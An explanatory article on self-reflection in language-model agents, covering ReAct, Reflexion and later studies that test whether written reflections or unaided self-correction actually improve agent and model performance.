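# Self-reflection in language-model agents: learning from failed attempts and writing rationales

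## Agents, trajectories and the kinds of text called reflection

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions one at a time, feeding the result of each action back to the model before the next choice. Such agents search websites, write and run code, and play text games. Researchers have tried to improve them by having the model write about its own behaviour: why an attempt failed, why a particular action made sense, or how good its latest sentence is. Researchers call all of this "self-reflection", but these methods need different things to work, and evidence for one does not by itself show that another works.

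A language model only continues a text prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, makes it an agent. The harness builds the prompt, extracts the action from the model's answer, carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as the model plus the harness.

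### The loop of observation, thought and action

One example is ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The game describes a room, accepts typed commands such as "open drawer 6", and reports the result in a sentence. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a run in which the task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The room contains a bed, two desks, six drawers, six shelves, a safe, a laundry hamper and a garbage can.

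At each step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ (here, the game's reply) and takes an action $a_t$ (here, a command). The context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is the history up to that point. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ assigns a probability to each possible action given that context. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model together with whatever the harness has put into the prompt.

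This notation comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which added a third kind of entry to the loop, the written thought. The paper enlarges the set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is only appended to the context $c_t$, giving $c_{t+1}$, and so becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next action.

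In the mug run, the first thought splits the task into finding a mug and then finding and using a lamp. The next thought lists places where a mug is likely to be. Other thoughts only track progress ("Now I find a mug (1). Next, I need to take it."). Yao and colleagues describe further uses, such as pulling the relevant fact out of a long observation or changing the plan when something unexpected happens.

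They got the model to write thoughts by showing it examples, without any training. For each type of household task, they added thoughts by hand to three complete runs and put two of these in the prompt. The model then continued in the same manner. Their question-answering examples have a thought before every action. In the household game, where a run can take more than fifty steps, the model itself determines when a thought appears.

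The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes this alternation of reasoning and action as a canonical control loop for agents that use tools through prompting. Some newer models have the loop built in. The report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes "interleaved thinking", in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls and the harness carries all earlier reasoning into each new turn.

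### Trajectories and the signal that judges them

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its observations, thoughts and actions in order. In the mug run, the agent searches the drawers and then goes to desk 1, where the game lists six objects, including a mug and a desk lamp. It takes the mug. Its next thought is that it needs a lamp, and it enters the command to go to desk 1, where it already is. The game reports that nothing happens. The agent then goes to desk 2, which has another mug but no lamp. Its next thought is nevertheless that it has found the lamp. Two commands to use the lamp have no effect, and the attempt fails.

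The evaluator judges whether an attempt succeeded or failed. It can be a suite of software tests, a fixed rule, an answer key or another language model. In Reflexion, the evaluator takes a trajectory and returns a reward, a number that scores the trajectory and often indicates only pass or fail. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from such scores by trial and error.

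Rewards can be hard to obtain. ALFWorld signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has gone wrong, so Shinn and colleagues had to add their own evaluator. They tried both a hand-written rule that catches repetitive or overlong runs and a language model. Rewards are even harder to obtain on ordinary websites. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web form that appears to go through without any indication of whether the agent filled in each field correctly. From here on, "failed trajectory" means a trajectory that some signal has marked as a failure.

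ALFWorld is an interactive environment, meaning it carries out the agent's commands and returns the result. Many tests of web agents instead use static evaluation, which compares the agent's choices with recorded steps without carrying them out.

### Two places to keep a lesson

By default, a model retains nothing from a failed run, even if the run contains something useful. A model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. But as van Duijn and colleagues point out, this leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the information is gone at the next call unless the harness supplies it again.

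One remedy is for the harness to store the lesson as text, in a list or a database, and paste it into later prompts. The task, the example runs, the current trajectory and any earlier lessons must all fit in the context window, the limited space that holds the prompt.

The other remedy is to change the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. For agents the common form is imitation learning, in which the examples are an expert's recorded actions. Given pairs of a state $s_i$ (what the agent could see) and the action $a_i$ that the expert took there, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

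$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to the expert's action in every recorded state. The formula contains no reward, which makes the method attractive where rewards are missing. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the model never encounters the consequences of actions other than the expert's. The method also needs a lot of data. BUTLER, the imitation-learning agent that Yao and colleagues use for comparison, learned from 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, while ReAct's prompt for the household game contains two worked examples.

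Researchers disagree about whether it is better to store what an agent learns in its weights or outside them. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, distinguish temporary methods, which work entirely within the prompt, from permanent updates to the weights. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes knowledge in the weights as hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update, and gives this as the reason most deployed agents keep their memories in stores that people can inspect.

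*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that an agent with a text memory can look up past experience but cannot build it into the computation behind its decisions. The paper proposes writing experience into a small set of additional weights while the agent is running. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) similarly argues that prompting can draw out reflective behaviour a model already has, but does not give it a new capacity for reflection.

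These objections do not really conflict. The first concerns maintenance and control, the others concern how deeply a lesson can affect behaviour, and a designer may reasonably care about either. Researchers can also have a model write explanations and then fine-tune on them. The wording is then no longer in the prompt, and any influence it has comes through the weights.

### A lesson from failure and a reason for an action

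After the failed mug run, Shinn and colleagues' agent wrote a short text explaining that it had planned to find the mug and then the lamp, but should have looked for the lamp first. It added that the lamp was on desk 1 and that next time it would go there, find the lamp and then look for the mug. The harness reset the room and put this text into the prompt. On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

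This is a reflection on failure, a text that says what went wrong in a failed trajectory and what to do differently. Such a text can be partly wrong. Judging by the trajectory, the order of the search was hardly the problem, because the lamp was on the same desk as the mug and the agent left without the lamp. On the second attempt, the agent again picked up the mug first, against its own advice, and visibly used only the location.

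By contrast, when the agent has the mug and needs the lamp in the first attempt, it writes that a desk lamp is likely to be on a desk, a side table, a shelf or the bed, or in a drawer, so it will check these one by one, starting with desk 1. This thought is a rationale, meaning text that gives reasons for an action. The agent is using general knowledge about lamps, since it lists a side table although the room has none. It needs neither a failure nor a verdict to write a rationale, and this one would have been just as reasonable if the lamp had been on a shelf.

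A model can also write a rationale for an action that has already been taken. When asked why someone in a record went to desk 1, it may write that lamps usually stand on desks. This is a post-hoc rationale, because the model is given the action before it writes the explanation. If the model is also given the result of that action and the result that opening a drawer would have had instead, the rationale is called grounded.

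The difference matters because it determines what information each text can contain. An agent that reflects on a failure has already acted and received a signal, so its reflection can include facts that weren't available when it acted, such as where the lamp was. A rationale written before the action can't include such facts, but it can still help by stating something the model might otherwise have overlooked. A post-hoc rationale can also draw on the recorded action, and a grounded rationale can draw on both that action and the outcomes.

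### One word for several methods

The literature uses "reflection" or "self-reflection" for three kinds of text. In Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues use "self-reflection" to mean explaining a failure. *On the Multi-turn Instruction Following for Conversational Web Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) names Reflexion and Self-RAG as inspirations for the "Reflection Module" in its web agent, Self-MAP. This module has a model write rationales for actions already on record, but it collects no incorrect trajectories. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) use "self-reflection" to mean that a model grades retrieved passages and its own sentences with special vocabulary items.

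Zhang and colleagues use "reflection" to mean an explanation of why an expert's action was better than the alternatives. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, "Reflect" is a step in every turn, in which the model compares the latest observation with the expected result.

The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) defines reflection as an agent's ability to evaluate and revise its planned actions based on feedback. This definition fits Reflexion well but not Self-MAP's module, which writes rationales for recorded actions without changing the actions.

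It is therefore more useful to set the label aside and put the same four questions to each system:

1. What is the text about?
2. Who or what says whether the behaviour was good?
3. When does the text go back into the model?
4. Where does it stay in the meantime?

A ReAct thought is about the current situation and the next step, and nobody judges it. It stays in the context, which goes back into the model at each later step of the same attempt, and the harness discards that context when the attempt is over. The reflection on the mug run is about a whole finished attempt that an evaluator has marked as failed. It is stored as text outside the model until the next attempt at the same task, when it goes back in.

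Of the four questions, the one about the judge is the easiest to overlook. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* separates internal feedback, which the agent's own model produces, from external feedback, which comes from the environment. The mug run gives some reason to be cautious about internal feedback, because the model wrote that it had found a lamp on a desk that had none, and the error became clear only from the game's reply. With an expert's recorded actions, the verdict is especially easy to miss because whoever chose the recording has already assumed that every action in it is correct.

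The timing also varies widely. An agent may reread a text later in the same attempt, on the next attempt at the same task, or on a new task. The text may also serve only as training material and never appear in a prompt again. A lesson such as "the lamp is on desk 1" is valuable on the next attempt at the same task but nearly worthless on a new task in a different room. "Lamps are usually on desks" would still apply there, but a capable model probably doesn't need that lesson.

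## Reflexion: explaining a failure and trying again

Reflexion gives an agent several attempts at the same task and has it write about each failure before trying again. When Shinn and colleagues developed it in 2023, getting an agent to learn from its mistakes usually meant training it, which needs many examples and a lot of computing power. Reflexion leaves the agent's weights unchanged, so any improvement has to come from a few sentences about earlier failures that the harness adds to the prompt.

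### The algorithm

The method has three parts. The actor is the agent that attempts the task, such as a ReAct agent in the household game. The evaluator judges each attempt. The self-reflection model is a language model prompted to explain what went wrong. It can be the same model as the actor, with a different prompt.

Let $\tau_n$ be the trajectory of attempt $n$, and let $m_n$ be the memory at the start of that attempt, a list of lessons that is empty at first. One round then goes as follows:

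1. The actor attempts the task with $m_n$ in its prompt and produces $\tau_n$.
2. The evaluator $M_e$ returns a reward $r_n = M_e(\tau_n)$.
3. If the attempt succeeded, or no attempts remain, the run ends.
4. Otherwise the self-reflection model $M_{sr}$ writes a lesson $\ell_n = M_{sr}(\tau_n, r_n, m_n)$.
5. The harness adds $\ell_n$ to the memory and drops the oldest lesson if the memory is full.
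6. The harness resets the environment to its starting state, and attempt $n+1$ begins.

Step 4 is the hardest. An agent that takes thirty actions and learns only that it failed must still work out which action was at fault. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and reinforcement learning usually handles it statistically, over many attempts. Reflexion instead has a language model read a single trajectory and find the mistake. Shinn and colleagues put two examples in the prompt to show the model what to write, each pairing a failed trajectory with a good reflection. They withheld the solution to the task itself so that the agent could not simply memorise it.

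To save space in the context window, the memory holds up to three lessons in the household game and one in the programming tasks. An agent on its twelfth attempt at the household game therefore has only the lessons from attempts nine, ten and eleven. An older lesson survives only if a later reflection repeated it, which can happen because the self-reflection model also receives the current memory.

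### A lesson about one room

In the mug run, the evaluator had very little information. An early draft of the paper treats two or more identical commands in a row that get the same reply from the game as a sign that the agent has lost track of its surroundings. The agent's two useless commands to switch on the lamp fit that description, but a rule that counts repeated commands can't detect the false belief behind them.

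The self-reflection model received more information, since its prompt contained the whole trajectory, including the game's list of the objects on desk 1. With the lamp's location in its memory, the agent succeeded on the second attempt. Shinn and colleagues report in the early draft that a ReAct agent without reflections also solved this task, on its sixth attempt.

The location helped only because the reset put the lamp back on desk 1. If the game had moved the objects between attempts, the same advice could have sent the agent to the wrong desk. So in the results below, a high score after many attempts at the same tasks doesn't show that the agent has become better at tasks of that type. Reflexion's main experiments did not test whether lessons can carry over to new tasks.

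### Household tasks

Shinn and colleagues ran the agent in 134 ALFWorld environments covering six types of task, such as finding a spatula in a drawer or chilling a tomato in the fridge. They used a hand-written rule to detect failures. The harness stopped the attempt and prompted the agent to reflect if the agent repeated the same action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions.

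Over 12 attempts, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks, or 97%. The baseline agent followed the same rule, but when the rule fired, the harness reset the room and let it start again without a reflection. According to the early draft, 63% of tasks succeeded on the first attempt, and the baseline reached 75%. So the paper's comparison already includes a form of plain retry, and the agent that reflected scored 22 percentage points higher.

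The 97% figure is cumulative. It counts a task as solved if any of the 12 attempts succeeded, and the agent could stop after a success because the game signaled it. The early draft aptly calls this the "success discovery rate". For a household robot that has to get a task right the first time, the success rate on the first attempt would be more relevant. Reflexion can't improve that rate because the memory is still empty.

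### Questions with an answer key

HotPotQA is a collection of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The evaluator checked the agent's answer against an answer key and accepted only exact matches. If the answer didn't match, the agent learned that it was wrong, wrote a reflection and tried again. Shinn and colleagues had also tried a looser comparison based on meaning, but it accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones, and a person then had to correct these mistakes.

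The Reflexion paper tested three OpenAI models on 100 questions in two set-ups. In one, a ReAct agent had to find the facts with a Wikipedia search tool. In the other, the prompt already contained the relevant passages, and the model only had to reason about them.

| Set-up | Model | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches Wikipedia | text-davinci-003 | 30% | 55% |
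| Agent searches Wikipedia | gpt-3.5-turbo | 26% | 38% |
| Agent searches Wikipedia | gpt-4 | 39% | 51% |
| Passages supplied | text-davinci-003 | 60% | 77% |
| Passages supplied | gpt-3.5-turbo | 57% | 71% |
| Passages supplied | gpt-4 | 68% | 80% |

Every combination improved by between 12 and 25 points. The largest gains went to text-davinci-003, the oldest of the three models, rather than GPT-4. So among models that were all fairly capable by 2023 standards, stronger ones did not necessarily benefit more.

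A reflection agent might do better simply because its prompt contains information about the previous attempt, even if the written lesson adds nothing. To check this, Shinn and colleagues compared agents that saw only their last trajectory with agents that also wrote a reflection on it. The agents that wrote reflections scored 8 points higher. This supports the reflection step but doesn't settle how much it contributes, because the difference is only eight questions in a sample of 100. Other researchers can repeat the comparison with the published code, which has settings for giving the agent no information, the last attempt, the reflection, or both.

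The transcripts in the paper's appendix also give reasons for caution. In one, the agent is asked which of two musicians, Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty, has been in more bands. It answers Doherty and is told that this is incorrect. On the second attempt it counts seven bands for each of them, concludes that Craig has been in more, and is marked correct. Its reasoning is no better than before, but there were only two possible answers, so being told that the first was wrong revealed the right one. A correct answer used during the run to tell the agent whether it was right is called an oracle label, and other researchers have objected to experiments that rely on one.

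In another transcript, the agent has to name the role on the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* that an actor in the television film *Grown-Ups* was best known for. It looks up Gorden Kaye, the sitcom's lead, who was not in the film, and gives his role. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have searched for Gorden Kaye, the same search that led to the wrong answer. On the successful attempt, it looks up Sam Kelly, who is in the film's cast list. Shinn and colleagues present the run as an example of reflection leading to a better search, but the advice in the printed reflection can't be what helped.

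### Programs and self-written tests

For programming, the agent produced its own failure signal. Given the description of a function, the model first wrote unit tests, which are short checks that the function returns the right output for a given input. The harness discarded tests that weren't valid code, kept at most six, and ran the agent's program against them. If a test failed, the model wrote a reflection, and its next prompt contained the old program, the test results and the reflection. Each new attempt therefore started from the previous program, whereas in the household game the agent started over.

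The agent submitted one final program per problem to the benchmark's hidden tests and got no feedback from them beforehand. This makes the comparison with an ordinary single answer from GPT-4 fairer than in HotPotQA, where the agent learned during the run whether its answer was right.

The benchmarks were HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems, in Python and Rust. Shinn and colleagues also assembled 40 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. The table shows the share of problems solved and two ways the agent's own tests could mislead it.

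| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed the agent's tests | Correct, among programs that failed the agent's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |
| LeetCode hard, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% | not given | not given |

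The 91% on HumanEval was the best published result at the time and became the figure most often associated with Reflexion. The doubling on the LeetCode problems was small in absolute terms, from three solved problems to six.

Shinn and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time, on the 50 hard Rust problems to find out which part produced the gains. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of the problems. It solved 52% with reflection but no tests, 60% with tests but no reflection, and 68% with the complete method.

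A plausible explanation for the drop to 52% is that, without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct, so it kept revising in every round and damaged programs that had been fine. With tests but no written explanation, the agent received test results and detailed messages from the Rust compiler, but its repairs didn't reflect them. The agent seems to have needed the written explanation to turn an error message into a suitable change.

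On this account, the tests show whether anything needs fixing, and the reflection is used to work out how to fix it. The results are consistent with this, but the differences are small. The four variants solved 30, 26, 30 and 34 of 50 problems, so each part of the argument rests on a difference of four problems, or eight percentage points. With 50 problems, the standard error for a score near 60% is about seven points, although testing every variant on the same problems reduces the role of chance somewhat.

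### When the tests are wrong

Reflexion lowered the score on only one benchmark, MBPP in Python, from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to weak tests. Programs that passed all the agent's own tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. In those cases the agent stopped revising too soon and submitted a faulty program.

This explains why the agent gained less on MBPP than on HumanEval, but it doesn't really explain why it scored below GPT-4 alone. If a faulty program passes on the first attempt, the agent submits it, but GPT-4 alone would have submitted the same one. Such cases can limit the agent's gain but can't push its score below GPT-4's. MBPP in Rust had about the same rate of misleading passes, yet the score there rose by 4.5 points.

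An agent can fall below the baseline only by turning correct programs into incorrect ones, unless it happened to start with worse programs. It had many chances to do this, because 59% of the MBPP Python programs that failed its own tests were in fact correct, the highest share on any of the four benchmarks measured. Shinn and colleagues considered this the less harmful error, because the agent might notice that a test was wrong and leave the program alone. The lower score suggests that it often changed the program instead. If so, the loss has the same cause as the 52% score in the Rust experiment, where the agent also revised programs without reliable evidence that they were wrong.

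### Weak models, shopping and ignored advice

The method also depends on the model's ability to explain its mistakes. StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, averaged 26% on HumanEval over eight runs both with and without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues concluded that useful self-correction emerges only in larger, stronger models. One weak model is limited evidence for such a general claim, but newer results also support it. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) tested Reflexion on simulated physics puzzles with two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. On one puzzle, the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 63.3% to 76.0%, while the 3-billion-parameter version fell from 8.3% to 2.0%. On another, the larger version more than doubled its score, while the smaller version's score barely changed.

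Reflexion failed in a different way on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tried 100 requests and stopped after four attempts at each, because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They attributed this to the amount of exploration the task requires. In ALFWorld, the game's replies show the agent what it can try next. Wikipedia's search engine handles imprecise queries, but a shop's often doesn't, so an agent that starts with a poor query may need a quite different idea to make progress.

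Comparing this with the mug run suggests, more specifically, that reflection helps when the failed trajectory contains the fact the agent was missing. In the mug run, the agent only had to pick that fact out when reflecting. A shopping attempt that never brought up the right product contains no such fact. The agent can record in its reflection that the query didn't work, but it has to get a better query from somewhere else.

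An agent may fail to act on a reflection even when it is correct. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, worked with small web-page tasks such as opening menus and ticking boxes. In preliminary tests, they saw an agent repeat the mistake named in its reflection, fail to return to the step where the correction applied, or alternate between wrong actions from earlier attempts. In their method, the self-reflection model has to name the step at which the agent went wrong and a replacement action. On the next attempt, the harness repeats the earlier steps and then carries out the replacement itself instead of leaving that choice to the agent. It also disables clicks that have already failed at that step, and deletes corrections for later steps once an earlier one changes.

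On 11 multi-screen tasks, Li and colleagues' agent completed 73.5% on the first attempt and 87.3% within five. It did worse on five difficult tasks when they switched off these controls. The approach suits web pages where the same click at the same step always has the same effect, so it depends even more than Reflexion on an exact reset.

### Reflexion in the agents of 2026

Reflexion now appears in textbooks such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which presents it as an extension of the basic loop in which an agent checks its output and tries again. The guide compares Reflexion's 91% on HumanEval with a baseline of 67%. In the original table, GPT-4 alone scored 80.1%, so the guide's comparison makes the gain look more than twice as large.

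Some recent agents reflect on a failure without restarting the task. One example is the agent in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), which solves puzzles that ask for the rule connecting several pairs of example grids. The agent runs its proposed rule on the examples. Where the rule fails, it gets back the input, the expected output and its own output, and uses them as it continues working on the same puzzle. The example grids are part of the puzzle, so the agent has a reliable check without seeing the answer to the final question.

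A real house can't be reset between attempts, because nobody can return every lamp and lock to its earlier state. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) therefore placed the whole Reflexion loop inside a single attempt. A language model judges the trajectory after every action. If it finds confused thoughts or repeated errors, the agent writes a reflection, and the harness adds up to three reflections to the current trajectory. In the published pseudocode, the harness multiplies the running reward by each new verdict of 0 or 1. After one verdict of 0, the reward therefore stays at zero, and the agent has to write a new reflection after every remaining step.

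On 250 tasks that involve several devices, five of the six models scored between 1.5 and 5.5 points lower with Reflexion than with no agent loop. Reflection accounted for little of the drop, since the scores were within about one point of those for ReAct alone. On 25 tasks about recovering from faults such as power cuts, three models did better with Reflexion than without a loop and three did worse, mostly by less than the margin of error.

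Reflexion now appears more often as a baseline for newer methods. Chandra and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 two attempts at each physics puzzle, with a reflection of at most five sentences in between. On their two hardest puzzles, the success rate was 21.3% with Reflexion against 11.0% with ReAct, and 32.0% against 20.0%. The two attempts together took about as many turns as a single, longer ReAct attempt, so extra turns are unlikely to explain the gain. Their own method reached 82.7% and 96.0%, but its agent had first practised on more than fifty other layouts of each puzzle, whereas the Reflexion agent could learn only from its one failed attempt.

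*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave Reflexion a harder test on ALFWorld. Agents reflected on a recorded failure, sometimes followed by several unrelated recordings, and were then placed just before a point where a mistake of the same type had occurred. In about two thirds of the ALFWorld cases, that point came from a different recording. Under these conditions Reflexion made little difference. With the open model Qwen3-32B it scored 50.6 for progress on the task, compared with 50.7 for ReAct, and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 it scored 52.7, compared with 49.3. The share of cases in which the agent avoided the earlier mistake rose slightly with one model and fell slightly with the other.

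Huang and colleagues also checked the explanations against annotations reviewed by people. Both models almost always identified room for improvement in a recorded attempt, but they also found the right steps and correctly explained the mistake in fewer than 30% of cases. For mistakes confined to a single step, the agents avoided repeating them 48.5% of the time after a fully correct diagnosis and 37.3% otherwise. Finding the right steps alone was associated with slightly more repeated mistakes. These are correlations, and a mistake that is easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid. Still, they suggest that the agent in the mug run was lucky, because its explanation was partly wrong but got the one fact it needed right.

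## Is it the reflection or the second attempt? Two controlled tests

An agent can score higher on a second attempt without having learned anything. If it is told that it failed and can try again, some of the new attempts will succeed by luck. A fair test of reflection needs a comparison agent that gets the same attempts and verdicts but no text about its failures, like the baseline in Reflexion's household game.

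### What retrying achieves by itself

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and no attempt influences the next. It fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability that it succeeds at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.4$ and $k = 3$, this gives $1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$. An agent that solves 40% of such tasks on the first attempt would solve 78% within three attempts, even if the harness wiped its memory between attempts.

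The agent gets this gain only if it is told whether each answer is right. Otherwise, it has to choose one of its three answers to submit, and an answer picked at random is still right only 40% of the time.

The formula also overestimates the benefit of retrying, because tasks differ in difficulty. If the 40% are easy tasks that the agent always solves, and it never solves the others, retrying adds nothing. Most cases fall between this extreme and the formula's prediction. In Reflexion's household game, the agent that restarted without reflections went from 63% to 75% over 12 attempts, where the formula predicts almost 100%. It evidently kept failing at the same tasks. Reflection can help most on such tasks, because it gives the agent a reason to do something different.

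With multiple-choice questions, the verdict also rules out an option. Take questions with five options and a model that gets 40% of them right. After "wrong", four options remain, and a random guess among them is right a quarter of the time. Accuracy rises to

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.55.$$

Each further guess adds another 15 points, so four guesses bring the score to 100%. The guesser never has to read the question.

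### Self-correction with and without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, applied this reasoning to published results on self-correction, including Reflexion's. They used GSM8K (1,319 grade-school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 five-option questions about everyday knowledge) and the 100 HotPotQA questions from the Reflexion experiments, this time without a search tool.

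The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds of correction. In one condition, the harness checked each answer against the answer key, the oracle labels that earlier experiments had relied on, and stopped as soon as the model was right. In the other, which Huang and colleagues call intrinsic self-correction, the model had no outside help and always went through both rounds. To save money, they tested GPT-4 on a random sample of 200 questions from each of the two larger sets.

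| Model | Condition | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | First answer | 75.9% | 75.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Up to two corrections, with answer key | 84.3% | 89.7% | 29.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | One unaided correction | 75.1% | 38.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Two unaided corrections | 74.7% | 41.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | First answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 | Up to two corrections, with answer key | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59.0% |
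| GPT-4 | One unaided correction | 91.5% | 79.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 | Two unaided corrections | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key. The largest gain was GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, from 75.8% to 89.7%, but random guessing would have done almost as well. The model first got 24.2% of the questions wrong, and two guesses among the four remaining options would fix half of those, for a score of 87.9%. GPT-4 did worse than random guessing even though it knew which of its answers were wrong. It reached 85.5%, while guessing would have given 91.0%.

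The other two sets have open answers, so elimination doesn't work there. A fair comparison would be a plain retry with the same answer key. Huang and colleagues did not run one, so the gains of 2 to 10 points on those sets may come from the model's review of its answer or just from asking again.

Without the answer key, every score was lower after two rounds than at the start. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell by half after one round. In one example, the model correctly answers that a thrust with a sharp sword would result in a puncture wound. When told to review the answer and "find problems" with it, the model reasons that fencers use blunted swords and changes its answer to "competition".

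That instruction implies that there was a mistake, and many of the wrong options in CommonSenseQA are loosely related to the question. The size of the drop therefore depends a lot on this prompt and this model, and GPT-4 lost only 2.5 points in the same round. But other review prompts didn't improve GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems either. The answer key had given the model no hint about how to repair a wrong answer, but it had kept the model from changing right ones.

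Huang and colleagues also tested whether self-correction is worth the extra model calls. On GSM8K, they compared a debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers, with a vote, which asked the model several times and took the most common answer. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. In another task, writing a text that contains 20 to 30 given words, self-correction had raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the original prompt had not asked for all the words. When Huang and colleagues added this request, the first answers included 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

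### Real feedback and newer models

One reply to these results is that agents often do get feedback. A compiler returns an error message, a test fails, or the household game reports that nothing happens. Huang and colleagues regard feedback from tools and the environment as legitimate, and object only when an experiment uses correct answers that nobody would have in practice. This objection applies to Reflexion's HotPotQA results, which depend on an oracle, but not to its programming results, where the agent wrote its own tests. The objection is harder to avoid for web agents tested on recorded pages, because an answer key is the only signal such a benchmark contains.

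Another reply is that GPT-3.5 is an old model. Newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often check their own work without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this checking in eight such models on five sets of maths problems. They counted everything a model wrote after first reaching an answer as reflection. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged. Overall, the reflections took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. This method misses mistakes that a model corrects before its first answer, so it probably understates the overall value of self-checking.

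*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models did better by revising their first answer or by answering again without seeing it, and repeated each test ten times. In the maths task, which was to match a given answer to one of four rationales, no model did significantly better by revising, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse. On questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 1.8 points from revising, the only significant gain in the study. When the models rated film reviews, revising made all five less accurate. Part of that loss came from a prompt that asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating, and the loss shrank when the prompt asked for changes only where there was a specific error.

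The models did detect many of their mistakes. On the maths task, they were 3 to 21 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one, but they often replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one. In another test, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its answer was correct. A random guess among the other three options would repair 33.3% of wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, GPT-4o was at chance, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 repaired only about 17%. Newer models didn't benefit from unaided revision either. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%.

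Tao and colleagues argue that this failure is unavoidable. A model's first answer $\hat{y}$ comes from the question $x$ and chance, so rereading it can't reduce the uncertainty $H$ about the correct answer $Y$:

$$H(Y \mid x, \hat{y}) = H(Y \mid x).$$

This is true of information, but a model may also need more computation. A long multiplication problem contains everything needed to solve it, yet people still catch errors by going through their work again. The human participants in the same study also had no outside help, and they improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on the maths task.

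Whether unaided correction works may therefore depend on how easy an answer is to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* using satisfiability problems, in which a model must assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one requires only care. After one unaided revision, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. No model changed a correct solution to an incorrect one in more than 2.1% of cases.

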